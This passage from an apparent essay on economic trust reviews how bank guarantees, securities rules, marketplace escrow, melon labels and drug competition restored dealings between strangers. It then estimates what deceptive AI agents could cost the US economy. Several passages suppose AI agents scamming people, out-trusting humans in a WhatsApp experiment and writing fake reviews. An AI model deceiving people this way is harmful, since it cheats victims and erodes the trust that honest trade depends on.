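Signed phone calls and bank refunds are recent additions to a set of institutions that Americans began building in the nineteenth century. In *Production of Trust* (1986), the sociologist Lynne Zucker described how American business changed between 1840 and 1920. At first, a shopkeeper trusted a supplier mostly because they had dealt with each other for years or shared a town, church or family. Then more than 30 million immigrants arrived, many people moved around the country, and firms opened and closed frequently, so more business took place between people with no shared past or background.

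Zucker argued that credentials, regulation and intermediaries took the place of personal acquaintance. An accountant could show a certificate to someone who had never heard of him. An escrow agent could hold a buyer's payment until the seller delivered. The Mercantile Agency, which opened in New York in 1841, collected reports from local correspondents on whether storekeepers paid their debts. A New York wholesaler could use these reports to decide whether to give credit to an Ohio storekeeper he had never met.

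This account fits the timing, but it covers a whole country over 80 years, without a comparison case. Growing trade may have produced the institutions, rather than the institutions producing the trade. No polls at the time measured Americans' trust in strangers. Individual cases allow a narrower test of whether people resumed dealing with strangers after a fraud or scandal, and whether the institution was the reason.

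### Bank deposits after 1933

About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Bad loans and falling prices, not fraud, ruined most of them. But depositors, like Akerlof's car buyers, couldn't tell good from bad, so they withdrew their money from sound and unsound banks alike. On 6 March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country. On 12 March he explained on the radio that the government would reopen the banks that officials judged sound, and the first ones reopened the next day. The economist William Silber found that within two weeks Americans had returned more than half of the cash they had hoarded.

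Silber attributes that return to an emergency law that let the Federal Reserve supply reopened banks with as much currency as they needed, which depositors took as a guarantee of all their money. Officials had only days to sort through thousands of banks, so the guarantee probably did more than the inspection. Deposit insurance can't have caused the return, because Congress didn't create the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation until June 1933, and its coverage, up to $2,500 per depositor, began in January 1934.

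Deposit insurance better explains why the runs didn't come back. Only nine insured banks failed in 1934. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because the weakest banks had already closed and the economy was recovering, but later runs have tended to start among depositors who weren't fully insured. When customers queued outside the British bank Northern Rock in 2007, the national scheme fully covered only their first £2,000. When customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day in 2023, more than 90% of the bank's deposits were above the insured limit.

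A guarantee also removes people's reason to be careful. Eight American states set up their own deposit insurance from 1908 onwards, and all eight schemes had collapsed by 1930. Charles Calomiris and Matthew Jaremski found that insured banks in these states attracted deposits from other banks and then took more risk with them. Depositors had stopped judging whether banks were safe, and state supervision was too weak to make up for it.

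### Food and drugs after 1906

By 1900 many Americans were eating food that strangers had processed hundreds of miles away. Government chemists had found borax and formaldehyde in it, and in early 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's meat plants. In June Congress passed a meat inspection law and the Pure Food and Drug Act. The second law banned adulterated or mislabelled food and drugs from interstate trade and required medicine labels to disclose ingredients such as alcohol, opium and cocaine.

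It is unknown whether buyers came back because of these laws. Sales of packaged food grew enormously in the following decades, but railways, refrigeration and national brands also spread, and companies like Heinz had their own reasons to protect their names. The pork trade offers a slightly better test. In the 1880s Germany, France and other European countries banned American pork, citing parasitic worms. Congress ordered inspection of exported meat in 1890 and 1891, and Germany lifted its ban within months. But the United States had also threatened to tax German sugar, so inspection may be only part of the reason.

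The drug rules had obvious weaknesses. The fine for a first offence was at most $200. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the law covered false statements about a medicine's ingredients but not false claims that it cured cancer. Makers didn't have to show that a drug was safe, and in 1937 a liquid antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The government could seize it only because the maker had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it didn't. Congress began to require evidence of safety in 1938.

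The labels may still have had some effect. The historian David Musto cites an estimate that sales of patent medicines containing opiates fell by about a third after the law. If that is right, disclosure helped people avoid one kind of product, which is more useful than making them wary of medicines in general.

### Shares after 1929

Investors who lost money in the crash of 1929 learned how little many companies had told them. The Securities Act of 1933 required anyone selling new shares to the public to publish audited accounts and a description of the business, and let buyers sue over false statements. A second law in 1934 required regular reports from companies already listed on stock exchanges and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce both laws.

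The economist George Stigler pointed out in 1964 that nobody had checked whether the Securities Act of 1933 helped investors. He compared new shares from the 1920s with new shares from around 1950, measuring each against the market. In both periods, a buyer was about a fifth behind the market after one year. Stigler reasoned that later buyers should have done clearly better if the law had kept out the worst offerings. He found that results varied less after the law, but thought this could mean that fewer risky young companies were selling shares.

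Critics found errors in Stigler's data and thought it supported the law more than he had claimed. Later studies are also more favourable to the law. Carol Simon showed in 1989 that it made little difference to new shares on the New York Stock Exchange, which already had its own disclosure rules. Off that exchange, buyers had overpaid for new companies' shares before 1933 but no longer did so afterwards. In 1964 Congress extended the reporting rules to large companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found that while this change was pending, those companies' shares gained roughly 11% to 22% compared with similar companies that already had to report. Disclosure rules seem to help most when investors have little information without them.

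The public returned to shares very slowly. A 1952 survey counted 6.5 million American shareholders, about 4% of the population, almost 20 years after the securities laws were passed. People who had lived through the Depression remained wary of shares for decades. The slow return shows that the rules couldn't quickly undo the effects of that experience, not that they failed. Registration can also falsely reassure investors. The SEC received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff's business between 1992 and 2008 but never uncovered the fraud.

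### Escrow, ratings and fake reviews

Online marketplaces are the clearest case of institutions getting strangers to trade, although there was no earlier trust to restore. Ratings give a seller a reputation that she can lose by cheating. Arbel (2024) writes that reputation used to work within small communities, and that rankings, reviews and stars now let complete strangers rely on it. In an experiment published in 2006, Paul Resnick and colleagues had an established eBay seller of vintage postcards sell matched lots under his own name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more when they could see his record.

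Escrow works even when a seller has no track record. On the Chinese marketplace Taobao, which opened in 2003, the site's payment service holds the buyer's money until she confirms that the goods have arrived. Taobao soon overtook eBay in China, partly because of escrow and partly because it charged sellers nothing.

Guarantees seem to improve sellers as well as reassure buyers. When eBay began refunding buyers whose goods never came or didn't match the description, Xiang Hui and colleagues found that sellers' quality rose and poor sellers left the site at a higher rate. A good reputation also became less valuable because buyers depended on it less. Hui and colleagues estimated that the policy raised total welfare by 2.9%.

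Ratings are less informative than they look. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) notes that unhappy buyers are less likely than happy ones to leave a rating. Suppose 10% of a seller's deliveries go wrong, and 20% of unhappy buyers leave a rating, compared with 60% of happy ones. Out of 100 sales, she will get 54 good ratings and 2 bad ones, so she will look 96% reliable when she is 90% reliable.

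Fake reviews do more damage because they favour the worst sellers. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio tracked about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited fake reviewers through Facebook groups. Ratings and sales rose while the recruiting lasted. When it stopped, one-star reviews increased, which suggests that the fake reviews had misled people into buying poor products. In an online shopping experiment by Jesper Akesson and colleagues, fake reviews cost shoppers about 12 cents for every dollar they spent.

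Fake reviews are more common where they cost less to post. Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could write one, with reviews on Expedia, where only people who had booked a room could, so a fake cost the price of a night's stay. Hotels whose neighbours had the most to gain from faking had more bad reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia. Language models have removed the small effort of writing a fake, so sites now have to rely on proof of purchase to deter them. The US Federal Trade Commission banned the sale and purchase of fake reviews in 2024, including those written by AI, with fines of more than $50,000 per violation.

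Buyers have kept using these sites despite this. The sites also refund people, so a shopper can doubt the reviews and still place the order.

### Labels on watermelons

Historical cases lack a comparison group, but field experiments can supply one. The economist Jie Bai's *Melons as Lemons* (2024) reports a 2014 experiment with 60 watermelon sellers, each in a different street market, in the northern Chinese city of Shijiazhuang. Nobody can taste a whole melon before buying it, and in a test with 300 melons, sellers could pick out sweeter ones but shoppers couldn't. Households said they would pay 28% more on average for a premium pile. Yet every stall sold one mixed pile at one price, and no seller was known for sweet melons, even though the same families came back each week.

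For eight weeks, surveyors labelled melons that sellers had chosen as premium. A random third of the sellers got stickers saying "premium watermelon", another third had the same words laser-cut into the rind, and the rest got no label. Neither label certified quality, since sellers could put it on any melon they liked. In a separate survey, consumers were willing to pay 23% more for a laser-cut melon and 4.5% more for one with a sticker, though the sticker premium was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of those willing to pay extra for the laser label said that it was expensive and hard for a bad seller to fake. They had seen too many counterfeit stickers for organic or pollution-free food.

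The laser label made sellers more honest. Sellers who used it put sweeter melons in their premium piles than the sticker group did, and earned 30% to 40% more than sellers without labels. In the sticker group, the premium pile was not reliably sweeter than the market average, and some sellers put stickers on everything except visibly bad melons. Bai also paid half of the sellers in each group a weekly bonus if their premium melons passed a sweetness test. Quality rose in both labelled groups, but the improvement lasted after the bonus ended only among sellers with the laser.

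Household diaries suggest why. Where melons had laser labels, families whose melons had all been excellent were 45% more likely to buy again than families who had never had an excellent one. Where melons had stickers, past experience made no clear difference. People who already thought the label meant nothing hardly changed their minds after a good melon, so honest sellers had little to gain from offering one. In this milder form of the feedback trap, people keep dealing with strangers but don't update their opinion of them.

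When surveyors found 57 of the sellers a year later, all had gone back to selling from a single pile. The laser machine cost about $8,000, nearly 12 times a stall's average profit for the season, and the extra earnings would have taken some 30 to 40 years to repay it. Small honest sellers may therefore be unable to afford a mark that is expensive enough for buyers to believe. Shoppers may also have credited the quality to a brand further up the supply chain rather than to the stall, in which case the seller would have lost that reputation along with the machine. The company that invented the technique later sold laser-branded melons in several cities.

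### An honest seller in Uganda

Medicine is harder to judge than fruit, even after use. Ugandan families usually treat malaria at home with tablets from a local shop and without a test. If a child doesn't recover, the tablets may have been fake, or the child may never have had malaria. *Can Good Products Drive Out Bad?* (Björkman Nyqvist, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) studied what happened when a reliable seller arrived. In each of 49 villages chosen at random from 99, a charity trained a local woman to sell genuine malaria drugs door to door at 20% to 30% below the usual price.

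About a year later, undercover shoppers went to every drug shop and asked for medicine for a sick uncle. The researchers tested six tablets from each purchase with a handheld laser scanner. In villages without the charity, 37% of the shops that stocked the drug sold fakes. Where the charity was active, the share of shops selling fakes was less than half as high, and prices were about 17% lower. Some shops had probably stopped stocking the drug and others had switched to genuine tablets, but the sample was too small to show how many did each.

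The change happened without inspections or fines. Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues attribute it to customers being able to compare sellers. When every shop may be selling fakes, a family whose tablets don't work can't tell whether the tablets were bad or the diagnosis was wrong. If the charity's tablets regularly work and the shop's don't, the shop's tablets are probably to blame, and the shop loses customers. The researchers think a for-profit competitor would have had much less effect, because both sellers could get away with selling fakes.

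Families only partly noticed the improvement. They were about 20% less likely than families elsewhere to think that the nearest shop sold fakes, although the true rate had fallen by more than half. The charity also led families to buy about a third more tablets for each child they treated with the drug, probably partly because its saleswomen sold only full courses. Families were no more likely than before to choose this drug over an older one.

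### Infant formula after 2008

Six years before the melon experiment, Shijiazhuang was at the centre of China's worst food scandal. Suppliers to Sanlu, a dairy company based there, had watered down milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical. The milk passed standard tests because they estimated protein from nitrogen, which melamine contains in large amounts. Nearly 300,000 infants fell ill and six died. Inspectors then found melamine in products from 22 of the country's 109 formula makers. The government had exempted Sanlu from quality inspections because it considered the company reliable.

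The government abolished the exemptions, passed a new food safety law in 2009, executed two men who had made or sold contaminated ingredients, and jailed Sanlu's chairwoman for life. Parents who could afford it bought foreign brands anyway. China's imports of milk powder of all kinds rose from about 100,000 tonnes in 2008 to more than 800,000 in 2013. So many shoppers were carrying formula over the border from Hong Kong that in March 2013 the city limited travellers to two tins each. Chinese brands regained the lead in their own market only around 2020, after the government tightened the rules again.

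Part of the reason was that buyers no longer believed the inspectors. Jie Bai, Ludovica Gazze and Yukun Wang studied Chinese dairy exports after the melamine scandal. Firms whose products had contained melamine lost 84% of their export revenue compared with the wider industry trend, and firms whose products were free of it lost almost two-thirds as much. Firms that government inspectors had cleared did no better than firms that nobody had inspected.

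The treatment of victims can't have helped. Most families were offered 2,000 yuan, or about $290, and a court jailed a father who had organised some of them to demand more. Parents also had good reason to accept very little risk. By the threshold in the worked example, if harm to a baby counts for 10,000 times as much as the saving on a cheaper tin, a domestic brand is worth buying only if fewer than one tin in 10,001 is dangerous. Even if new rules had removed nearly all the contamination, parents could still have been better off buying a foreign brand.

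Chinese parents kept relying on strangers but switched to ones in New Zealand and the Netherlands, much as Madoff's neighbours moved their money from advisers to insured banks. People seem to look for the nearest substitute they trust before they give up on strangers altogether, and this hurts honest people in the group they leave.

### Do checks crowd out trust?

Nobody measured generalized trust in any of these cases, and there is an argument that it would not have risen. Escrow gives a buyer assurance, so when her parcel arrives, she may conclude that the system works and learn nothing about sellers. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* illustrates this with two competing companies that promise not to use a cheap but polluting process. If they have only given their word, each year of good behaviour gives them a reason to trust each other, whereas under a signed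 contract each can assume that the other complies only because of the contract.

In 2002 experiments by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan, people who had cooperated under binding contracts attributed their cooperation to the contract and trusted each other less once it was gone, while people with non-binding agreements credited each other.

Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2000), in *More Order with Less Law*, argue that half-effective enforcement can make people less honest. In their model, someone decides whether to make a deal with a stranger. If she refuses, both get 0. If she accepts and he keeps his word, both get 1. If he cheats, a court catches him with probability *p*. If it catches him, she still gets 1 and he loses *c*, leaving him with 1 − *c*. If it doesn't, she loses *a* and he gets 1 + *b*. On average, he gains by cheating as long as *p* is below *b*/(*b* + *c*). She gains by dealing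 with a known cheat once *p* is above *a*/(1 + *a*), because the court will compensate her often enough.

With *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, these two thresholds are 67% and 50%, and enforcement has a different effect in each range.

| Chance that a cheat is caught | What the first person does | Who earns more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | Deals only with people she judges honest | Honest people (1, against 0 for cheats) |
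| 60% | Deals with everyone | Cheats (1.1 on average, against 1) |
| 80% | Deals with everyone | Nobody gains by cheating |

Bohnet and colleagues assume that whichever disposition earns more becomes more common over time. They therefore predict that honesty spreads when enforcement is weak, because people choose their partners carefully, and declines when enforcement is moderate, because people stop being careful. A laboratory experiment supported this prediction.

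Weak enforcement rewards honesty only if people can sense who is honest, and that is much harder when the stranger may be an AI agent. In the scam experiment on WhatsApp, volunteers trusted the agent more than the human. People who can't tell which strangers are honest must refuse everyone or be cheated. The warning about middling enforcement still applies, because rules that compensate most victims but rarely catch the operator would encourage people to deal with any agent and leave lying profitable.

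Other evidence suggests that checks and trust can support each other. Lumineau (2017), in *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust*, explains that researchers have not settled whether contracts between companies support trust or crowd it out. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* describes work by Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger that challenges the crowding-out view. They found that companies with more detailed contracts tended to have closer and more cooperative relationships, although companies that get on well may write better contracts.

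How a rule comes about may also matter. *Trust and the Law* (2022) reviews experiments in which rules imposed from outside tended to weaken people's motivation to trust, while rules that participants had voted for tended to increase cooperation.

The most careful recent test is *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2025). In each session, seven employers hired from ten workers over 15 rounds. Workers could always slack after accepting a wage. At the start, the researchers made some employers trusting by showing them examples of earlier workers behaving well, and made others distrustful by showing them examples of workers behaving badly. They also varied enforcement. In the weakest version, employers could break their promises about pay and couldn't recognise a worker they had hired before. In the next, promised wages were binding. In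 the strongest, employers could also see how each worker had performed for them before.

Trust made no difference under weak enforcement, because employers broke their promises and even fair-minded workers stopped trying. When wages were binding, trust helped at first, but the effect faded. When wages were binding and there was also a record of past work, trusting employers offered good pay, learned which workers worked hard in return, and kept hiring them. Distrustful employers offered low pay from the start, so they never learned which workers would have responded to better pay. Better enforcement therefore produced large gains only among people who began with some trust.

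These results fit the slow recovery in China and the sceptical shoppers who ignored stickers. A check introduced after trust has collapsed may do little, because people don't use it enough to discover that it works. If so, checks on AI agents would do more good if introduced before a wave of deception than after one. Bartling and colleagues also confirm that strong enough enforcement can make trust unnecessary, as deposit insurance does for small savers.

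### The rise of trust in Denmark

Danes became more trusting as their institutions improved, which would not be expected if institutions only replaced trust. *Danish Exceptionalism* (Sønderskov and Dinesen, 2014) reports that 47% of Danes said in 1979 that most people can be trusted, about the same as in the United States, and that the share had reached 79% by 2009. The other answer in the survey was that you can't be too careful, so part of the rise may reflect less caution rather than more trust.

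Over 30 years, trust in Denmark rose at roughly the same pace within almost every generation, so millions of adults must have become more trusting. This is hard to reconcile with Uslaner's view that people keep the level of trust they learned as children. Younger and better-educated Danes were also replacing older, less trusting ones. Inequality and ethnic diversity, which many researchers expect to lower trust, both increased over the same period.

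Sønderskov and Dinesen give part of the credit to better state institutions. Measures of the quality of Danish government improved, and so did people's trust in parliament, the courts, the police and the public sector. To check which kind of trust came first, they used interviews with the same Danes in 1990, 1999 and 2008. People who trusted institutions more in 1999 were more likely to trust strangers in 2008, even after accounting for their earlier trust in strangers. Trust in strangers did not predict later trust in institutions.

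The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Only 324 people answered all the relevant questions in all three interviews, and in a larger sample that needed just two interviews, the effect was barely statistically significant. The effect also seems too small to explain much of the rise. Moving from the lowest possible trust in institutions to the highest raised the predicted chance of trusting strangers by 31 percentage points, but Danes' average trust in institutions moved by only about a tenth of that scale over the period. That would account for roughly 3 points of the 32-point rise. Good government may also build trust by making people behave more honestly, which this calculation would miss.

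The Danish institutions were courts, police and public offices, where people experience fair or unfair treatment firsthand. Escrow services and melon labels are quite different, and nobody has shown that they raise generalized trust. The Danish evidence does count against the strong form of the crowding-out argument, that more reliable institutions make people less trusting.

### What the successes had in common

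Four features recur in the cases where people went back to dealing with strangers: independent checks, consequences for cheats, refunds for victims, and a hard-to-forge mark for honest sellers. No single case clearly had all four.

| Case | Independent check | Cost to the cheat | Compensation | Hard-to-forge mark | Did people resume dealing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US banks from 1933 | Bank examiners | Owners lose their stake | Yes | Partly (insured status) | Yes, within weeks |
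| Food and drugs, 1906 | Government chemists | Small fines | No | No | Unclear |
| Shares, 1933–34 | Auditors | Lawsuits, prosecution | Through the courts | No | Slowly |
| Online marketplaces | The site holds the payment | Lost sales and rating | Yes | Partly (ratings) | Yes |
| Laser-cut melons | None that buyers saw | Lost repeat customers | No | Yes | Yes, while the labels lasted |
| Malaria drugs in Uganda | None, but an honest rival | Lost customers | No | No | Partly |
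| Chinese infant formula | Inspectors few believed | Prison, execution | Small | No | After about a decade |

A penalty for cheating is the only feature shared by every case in the table, including China, where the penalties were extreme but trust was not restored. How well a penalty deters fraud depends on how likely cheats are to be caught. If a fraud earns 100 and the authorities catch one cheat in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 10,000 to make the fraud unprofitable. If they catch half, it only has to exceed 200. In Uganda, customers could detect cheating themselves, and losing their business was a sufficient penalty. In China, parents had just learned that the people responsible for detecting fraud had exempted the worst offender.

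The fastest recoveries occurred where victims were compensated. Compensation is the most promising feature for a time when trust has already fallen, because it lets people save with a bank without trusting bankers, or shop on eBay without trusting the reviews. But someone has to pay for it. The state deposit schemes failed because nobody who could have restrained the banks had enough reason to do so, whereas the British refund rules charge the banks that handled the fraudulent payments, giving them a reason to prevent fraud.

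Signals of quality lose their value when they become easy to copy, as stickers did in China and tailored cover letters did on Freelancer.com. The laser-cut melon label was hard to forge, as a digital signature is, but it also let families connect a good or bad melon with its label and act on that the following week. An AI agent's signature would work the same way only if the operator had to keep it long enough for people to act on a bad experience.

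## What a loss of trust would cost

Checks on strangers cost money, so how much to spend on them depends on what a loss of trust would cost. Economists have been estimating the value of trust to whole economies for almost 30 years, and their estimates range from very large to nearly nothing. None of them studied AI agents, but their results, combined with the evidence on fraud victims and East Germany, give a rough idea of the possible cost.

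### Four kinds of cost

Deceptive agents can make people poorer in four ways. Victims lose money, everyone else spends time and money on checking for deception, and some honest dealings stop happening. If people come to trust strangers less in general, the whole economy may also grow more slowly.

Direct losses are the easiest to count. Malek Ash reports that scams cost American adults an estimated $68 billion in 2025, about 0.2% of a US economy of roughly $30 trillion. The true figure may be higher. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025) cites a Federal Trade Commission estimate of up to $158 billion a year. Its own survey of 3,087 Americans, which didn't use a random sample, found that 19% had lost money to a scam in the past year, about three times Gallup's 6%. Nobody knows how much of this money AI agents took. If agents doubled the number of victims and the average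 loss stayed the same, annual losses would rise by $68 billion, based on Ash's figure.

*Trust and Growth* (Zak and Knack, 2001) models how time spent checking on others reduces economic output. In the model, each person hands her savings to a broker, who knows the true return and may keep some of it for himself. She divides her time between paid work and investigating him, and stops investigating when another hour of it would recover no more than she could earn in an hour. The more likely brokers are to cheat, the more time people spend investigating and the less the economy produces. If cheating is bad enough, people save too little for the economy to grow.

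Based on the model, we can value the time people spend on checks at roughly what they could earn in that time. Suppose deceptive agents make each of 260 million American adults spend one extra minute a day working out whom they are dealing with. That is about six hours a year each, or 1.6 billion hours in all. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $32 billion, nearly half the cost of all the scams Gallup counted. The one minute is a guess, but a large cost for checking would not be surprising, since spam cost other people about 100 times what it earned.

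When a sale doesn't happen, the loss is what the buyer and seller would have gained from it, which is usually much less than the price. Suppose a woman decides not to buy a $50 lamp from an unknown shop. If the lamp was worth $60 to her and would have cost the shop $40 to supply, they lose $20 between them. If she buys a similar lamp from a shop she knows, most of that loss disappears, although the unknown shop still loses a customer.

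There is hardly any evidence on how many dealings people give up, because nobody has counted the purchases that wary scam victims don't make. If Americans moved 1% of their roughly $20 trillion of yearly spending away from unfamiliar sellers, and lost 10 cents of benefit on each dollar moved, the cost would be $20 billion. Adding the extra scams and checking would bring the total to $120 billion a year, or 0.4% of the economy.

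Lower trust is thought to slow growth mainly through more checking and more abandoned dealings. Any estimate of its effect on national income therefore already includes part of both, so adding their costs to that estimate counts some losses twice.

### Trust and economic growth

In 1997 Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer compared 29 market economies. They found that where 10 percentage points more of the population trusted others, income per head grew about 0.8 points a year faster. Zak and Knack extended the comparison to 41 countries between 1970 and 1992. Their equation was

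growth = 0.063 × trust + the effects of starting income, schooling and the price of investment goods

where growth is in percent a year and trust is the percentage of people who say that most people can be trusted. By this estimate, a country with 15 points more trust grows almost a point faster each year. After 22 years it would be about 23% richer than an otherwise similar country.

Growth may also increase trust. A World Economic Forum article (2015) describes estimates that a 1% rise in national income makes a person about one percentage point more likely to become trusting. An effect that large can't hold over decades, because American income per head more than doubled between 1972 and 2018 while trust fell. But even a much smaller effect would make trust look more beneficial than it is. Half of Zak and Knack's trust figures came from the middle of the period they studied and the rest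 from later, so in many countries some of the growth happened before trust was measured.

Zak and Knack used religion as an instrument to try to rule out the possibility that growth raises trust. The shares of Catholics, Muslims and Orthodox Christians in a country predict its level of trust, and growth since 1970 can hardly have changed those shares much. The estimated effect of trust on growth was almost the same with the instrument, at 0.060. This method works only if religion affects growth solely through trust, which is doubtful because religion may also affect schooling or the law.

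These figures are also hard to apply to AI agents. People in high-trust countries may trust each other because they are more honest, in which case honesty rather than trust may be producing the growth. AI agents could lower trust without making any human less honest, and country comparisons can't show how that would affect growth.

Later studies mostly found smaller effects. *Trust and Growth* (Roth 2024) reviews two of them. In 2004, Sjoerd Beugelsdijk and colleagues found that Zak and Knack's result held up well under different methods, but Knack and Keefer's held up only to a limited extent. Niclas Berggren and colleagues later tested the effect of trust in 63 countries during the 1990s. After they removed outliers, mainly China, the effect was statistically significant in only 10% of their 1,140 regressions, and on average it was half as large as earlier studies had reported.

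Roth followed 75 countries from 1980 to 2019, which allowed comparisons of the same country at different times. Growth rose with trust up to a point and then fell:

growth = 0.119 × *T* − 0.0013 × *T*² + other effects

In Roth's study, one more point of trust changes yearly growth by 0.119 − 0.0026 × *T* points, where *T* is the percentage of people who trust others. At the American level of 34%, it raises growth by about 0.03 points, half of Zak and Knack's figure. At the Danish level of 74%, it lowers growth by about 0.07 points. Roth suggests that very high trust may make people complacent or make it easier for interest groups to organise against reform. Growth peaks at 44% trust in this study but at 30% in an earlier one by Roth, so the position of the peak is uncertain. Many of the trust figures are also Roth's estimates for years without a survey.

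| Study | Countries and period | Effect of one point of trust on yearly growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knack and Keefer | 29, 1980–92 | 0.08 points |
| Zak and Knack | 41, 1970–92 | 0.06 points |
| Berggren and colleagues | 63, 1990s | About 0.03 points, often not significant |
| Roth | 75, 1980–2019 | 0.03 points at 34% trust, negative above 44% |

Denmark's history also counts against a large effect, at least in a country where trust is already high. Trust there rose by 32 points between 1979 and 2009. By Zak and Knack's figure, that should have added two points to yearly growth, but the Danish economy grew more slowly in the 2000s than in the 1980s.

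Zak and Knack found that trust matters less in richer countries. In a version of their equation that allows for this, the effect of a point of trust starts at 0.117 and falls by 0.010 for every $1,000 of income per head. It reaches zero at about $11,700, roughly the income of the richest countries in 1970. This may be because rich countries have courts and guarantees that provide assurance where trust is lacking.

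*Social Capital and Economic Growth* (Xue, Reed and van Aert, 2023) combined 993 estimates from 81 studies of the link between economic growth and social capital, meaning the norms and networks that help people cooperate. About a third of the estimates used trust as the measure of social capital. Less precise estimates tended to show larger effects, which suggests that researchers and journals had favoured striking results. Correcting for this reduced the average link from 0.16 to between 0.05 and 0.08, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.10 counts as small. The link was weaker still in the United States. These figures show how consistently growth goes together with social capital, not how much income a given rise in trust would bring.

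Comparing US states avoids some of the differences between countries. Dincer and Uslaner (2007), in *Trust and Growth*, found that 10 points more trust in a state went with 0.5 points more growth in income per head, and 2.5 points more growth in employment over a decade. But people can move to states that are doing well, which can change both trust and employment.

### Trust inherited from immigrants

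Algan and Cahuc (2010), in *Inherited Trust and Growth*, came closer to establishing cause and effect by using data on the descendants of immigrants. Americans whose families came from trusting countries tend to be more trusting themselves. The General Social Survey records where respondents' ancestors came from and how many of their parents and grandparents were born in the United States, which lets researchers estimate when each family arrived. Descendants' answers may still partly reflect how trusting people in the home country were when the family left, so the answers of people whose families left France before 1910 can differ from those of people whose families left later.

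Algan and Cahuc used this to estimate how inherited trust had changed between 1935 and 2000 in 24 countries and regions. Trust inherited from France fell by almost 9 points, while trust inherited from Sweden rose. They then compared these changes with changes in income in the countries of origin. Because this compares each country with its own past, fixed features such as geography can't explain the result. Growth in France is also unlikely to have caused the trust of people who grew up in America. As a check, Algan and Cahuc assigned Americans random countries of origin, and the link between their trust and trust in the assigned country disappeared.

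"Inherited Trust and Growth" estimates that income per head in 2000 would have been 17% higher in Italy, 11% in France, 7% in Germany and 6% in the UK if these countries had inherited as much trust as Sweden. The estimated gain is 69% for Russia and an implausible 546% for Africa. In Roth's data, average trust is 63% in Sweden, 38% in the UK and 23% in France. Dividing the income gains for the four Western European countries by their present trust gaps with Sweden gives 0.2% to 0.5% of income per percentage point of trust.

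That conversion is rough, and so are the underlying figures. In a comment also titled *Inherited Trust and Growth*, Müller, Uslaner and Torgler (2012) point out that the 1935 estimates rely on tiny samples for most countries of origin. When they used home-country trust surveys that they considered more reliable, the link between trust in those countries and trust inherited in 1935 was much weaker. They did not dispute the link between inherited trust and growth. Emigrants may also have differed from those who stayed, and a war or a dictatorship could have damaged both a country's trust and its economy.

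### When less trust pays

Jeffrey Butler, Paola Giuliano and Luigi Guiso studied individuals instead of countries in a 2016 paper. Using the European Social Survey, they found that people's income rises with their trust up to a point and then falls. They argue that people who trust too little miss good opportunities, while those who trust too much take too many risks and get cheated more often. They estimated that either mistake costs about as much income as not going to college.

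If people do best when their trust roughly matches how honest others are, they would do better to trust strangers less when deceptive agents make strangers less honest on average. Some loss of trust would then save people money, and only distrust beyond that would add to the damage. It is hard to tell from a survey how much of a decline in trust is warranted and how much is excessive.

Believing that the world is unfair doesn't reliably protect people from fraud, though. In the survey by DeLiema and colleagues, 25% of the people most convinced of this had lost money to a scam in the past year, compared with 17% of those least convinced. Some of them may have come to see the world as unfair because they were scammed.

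### From victims to average trust

To find how far victims lower average trust, multiply the share of adults cheated each year by the number of years their trust stays low and by the points of trust each victim loses. For 6% of adults, two years and 10 points, that gives

0.06 × 2 × 10 = 1.2 points

Doubling the number of victims would take off another 1.2 points, a tenth of the American decline from 1972 to 2018.

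Using the pessimistic range from the panel surveys, 3 to 11 points per victim, instead of 10 gives a fall of 0.3 to 1.4 points. These estimates are too high if some people are cheated more than once. In the Gallup survey, about four in ten people who had ever been scammed had been scammed repeatedly. If the same share of this year's victims were also victims last year, 9.6% of adults would be less trusting at any time, instead of 12%, and the fall would be 1 point instead of 1.2.

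### Three scenarios

To compare scenarios, suppose that AI agents double the number of scam victims in the United States, adding another 6% of adults each year for ten years. Roth's result at the American level of trust implies that income after ten years would be about 0.3% lower for each point of trust lost, while Zak and Knack's result implies about 0.6%. Algan and Cahuc's figures, at 0.2% to 0.5%, are close to this range, though they describe changes over much longer periods. The true effect could also be zero in a country as rich as the United States.

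The East German results point to a higher figure. People in work earned €84 less a month for each 0.1 standard deviations of lost trust, which is about 4 percentage points on a question where half of people choose trust. If average pay was €2,000 a month, that is about 1% of income per point. But this estimate attributes all of the lost income to lost trust. Lichter and colleagues found that lower education was a main reason incomes were lower. They think distrust discouraged people from investing in education, but the regime also kept some people out of university. The other study of Stasi informers found no effect on household income, so 1% is better treated as an extreme case.

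In the mildest scenario, people distrust only AI and the affected channels. They ignore unknown callers, doubt chatbots and buy from shops they know, but they trust people in general as much as before. The cost in this case is the $120 billion from extra scams, checking and abandoned dealings.

In a second scenario, victims also lose trust in people generally, but nobody else does. Average trust falls by 0.3 to 1.4 points.

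In the worst scenario, suspicion spreads to everyone, as it did under the Stasi. A one-standard-deviation increase in informers lowered trust by about 4 points, and the whole informer network lowered it by about 11.

| Scenario | Fall in trust | Income lost after ten years, at 0.3% per point | At 0.6% per point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distrust stays with AI and its channels | None | None | None |
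| Only victims lose trust | 0.3 to 1.4 points | 0.1% to 0.4% | 0.2% to 0.8% |
| Suspicion spreads to everyone | 4 to 11 points | 1.2% to 3.3% | 2.4% to 6.6% |

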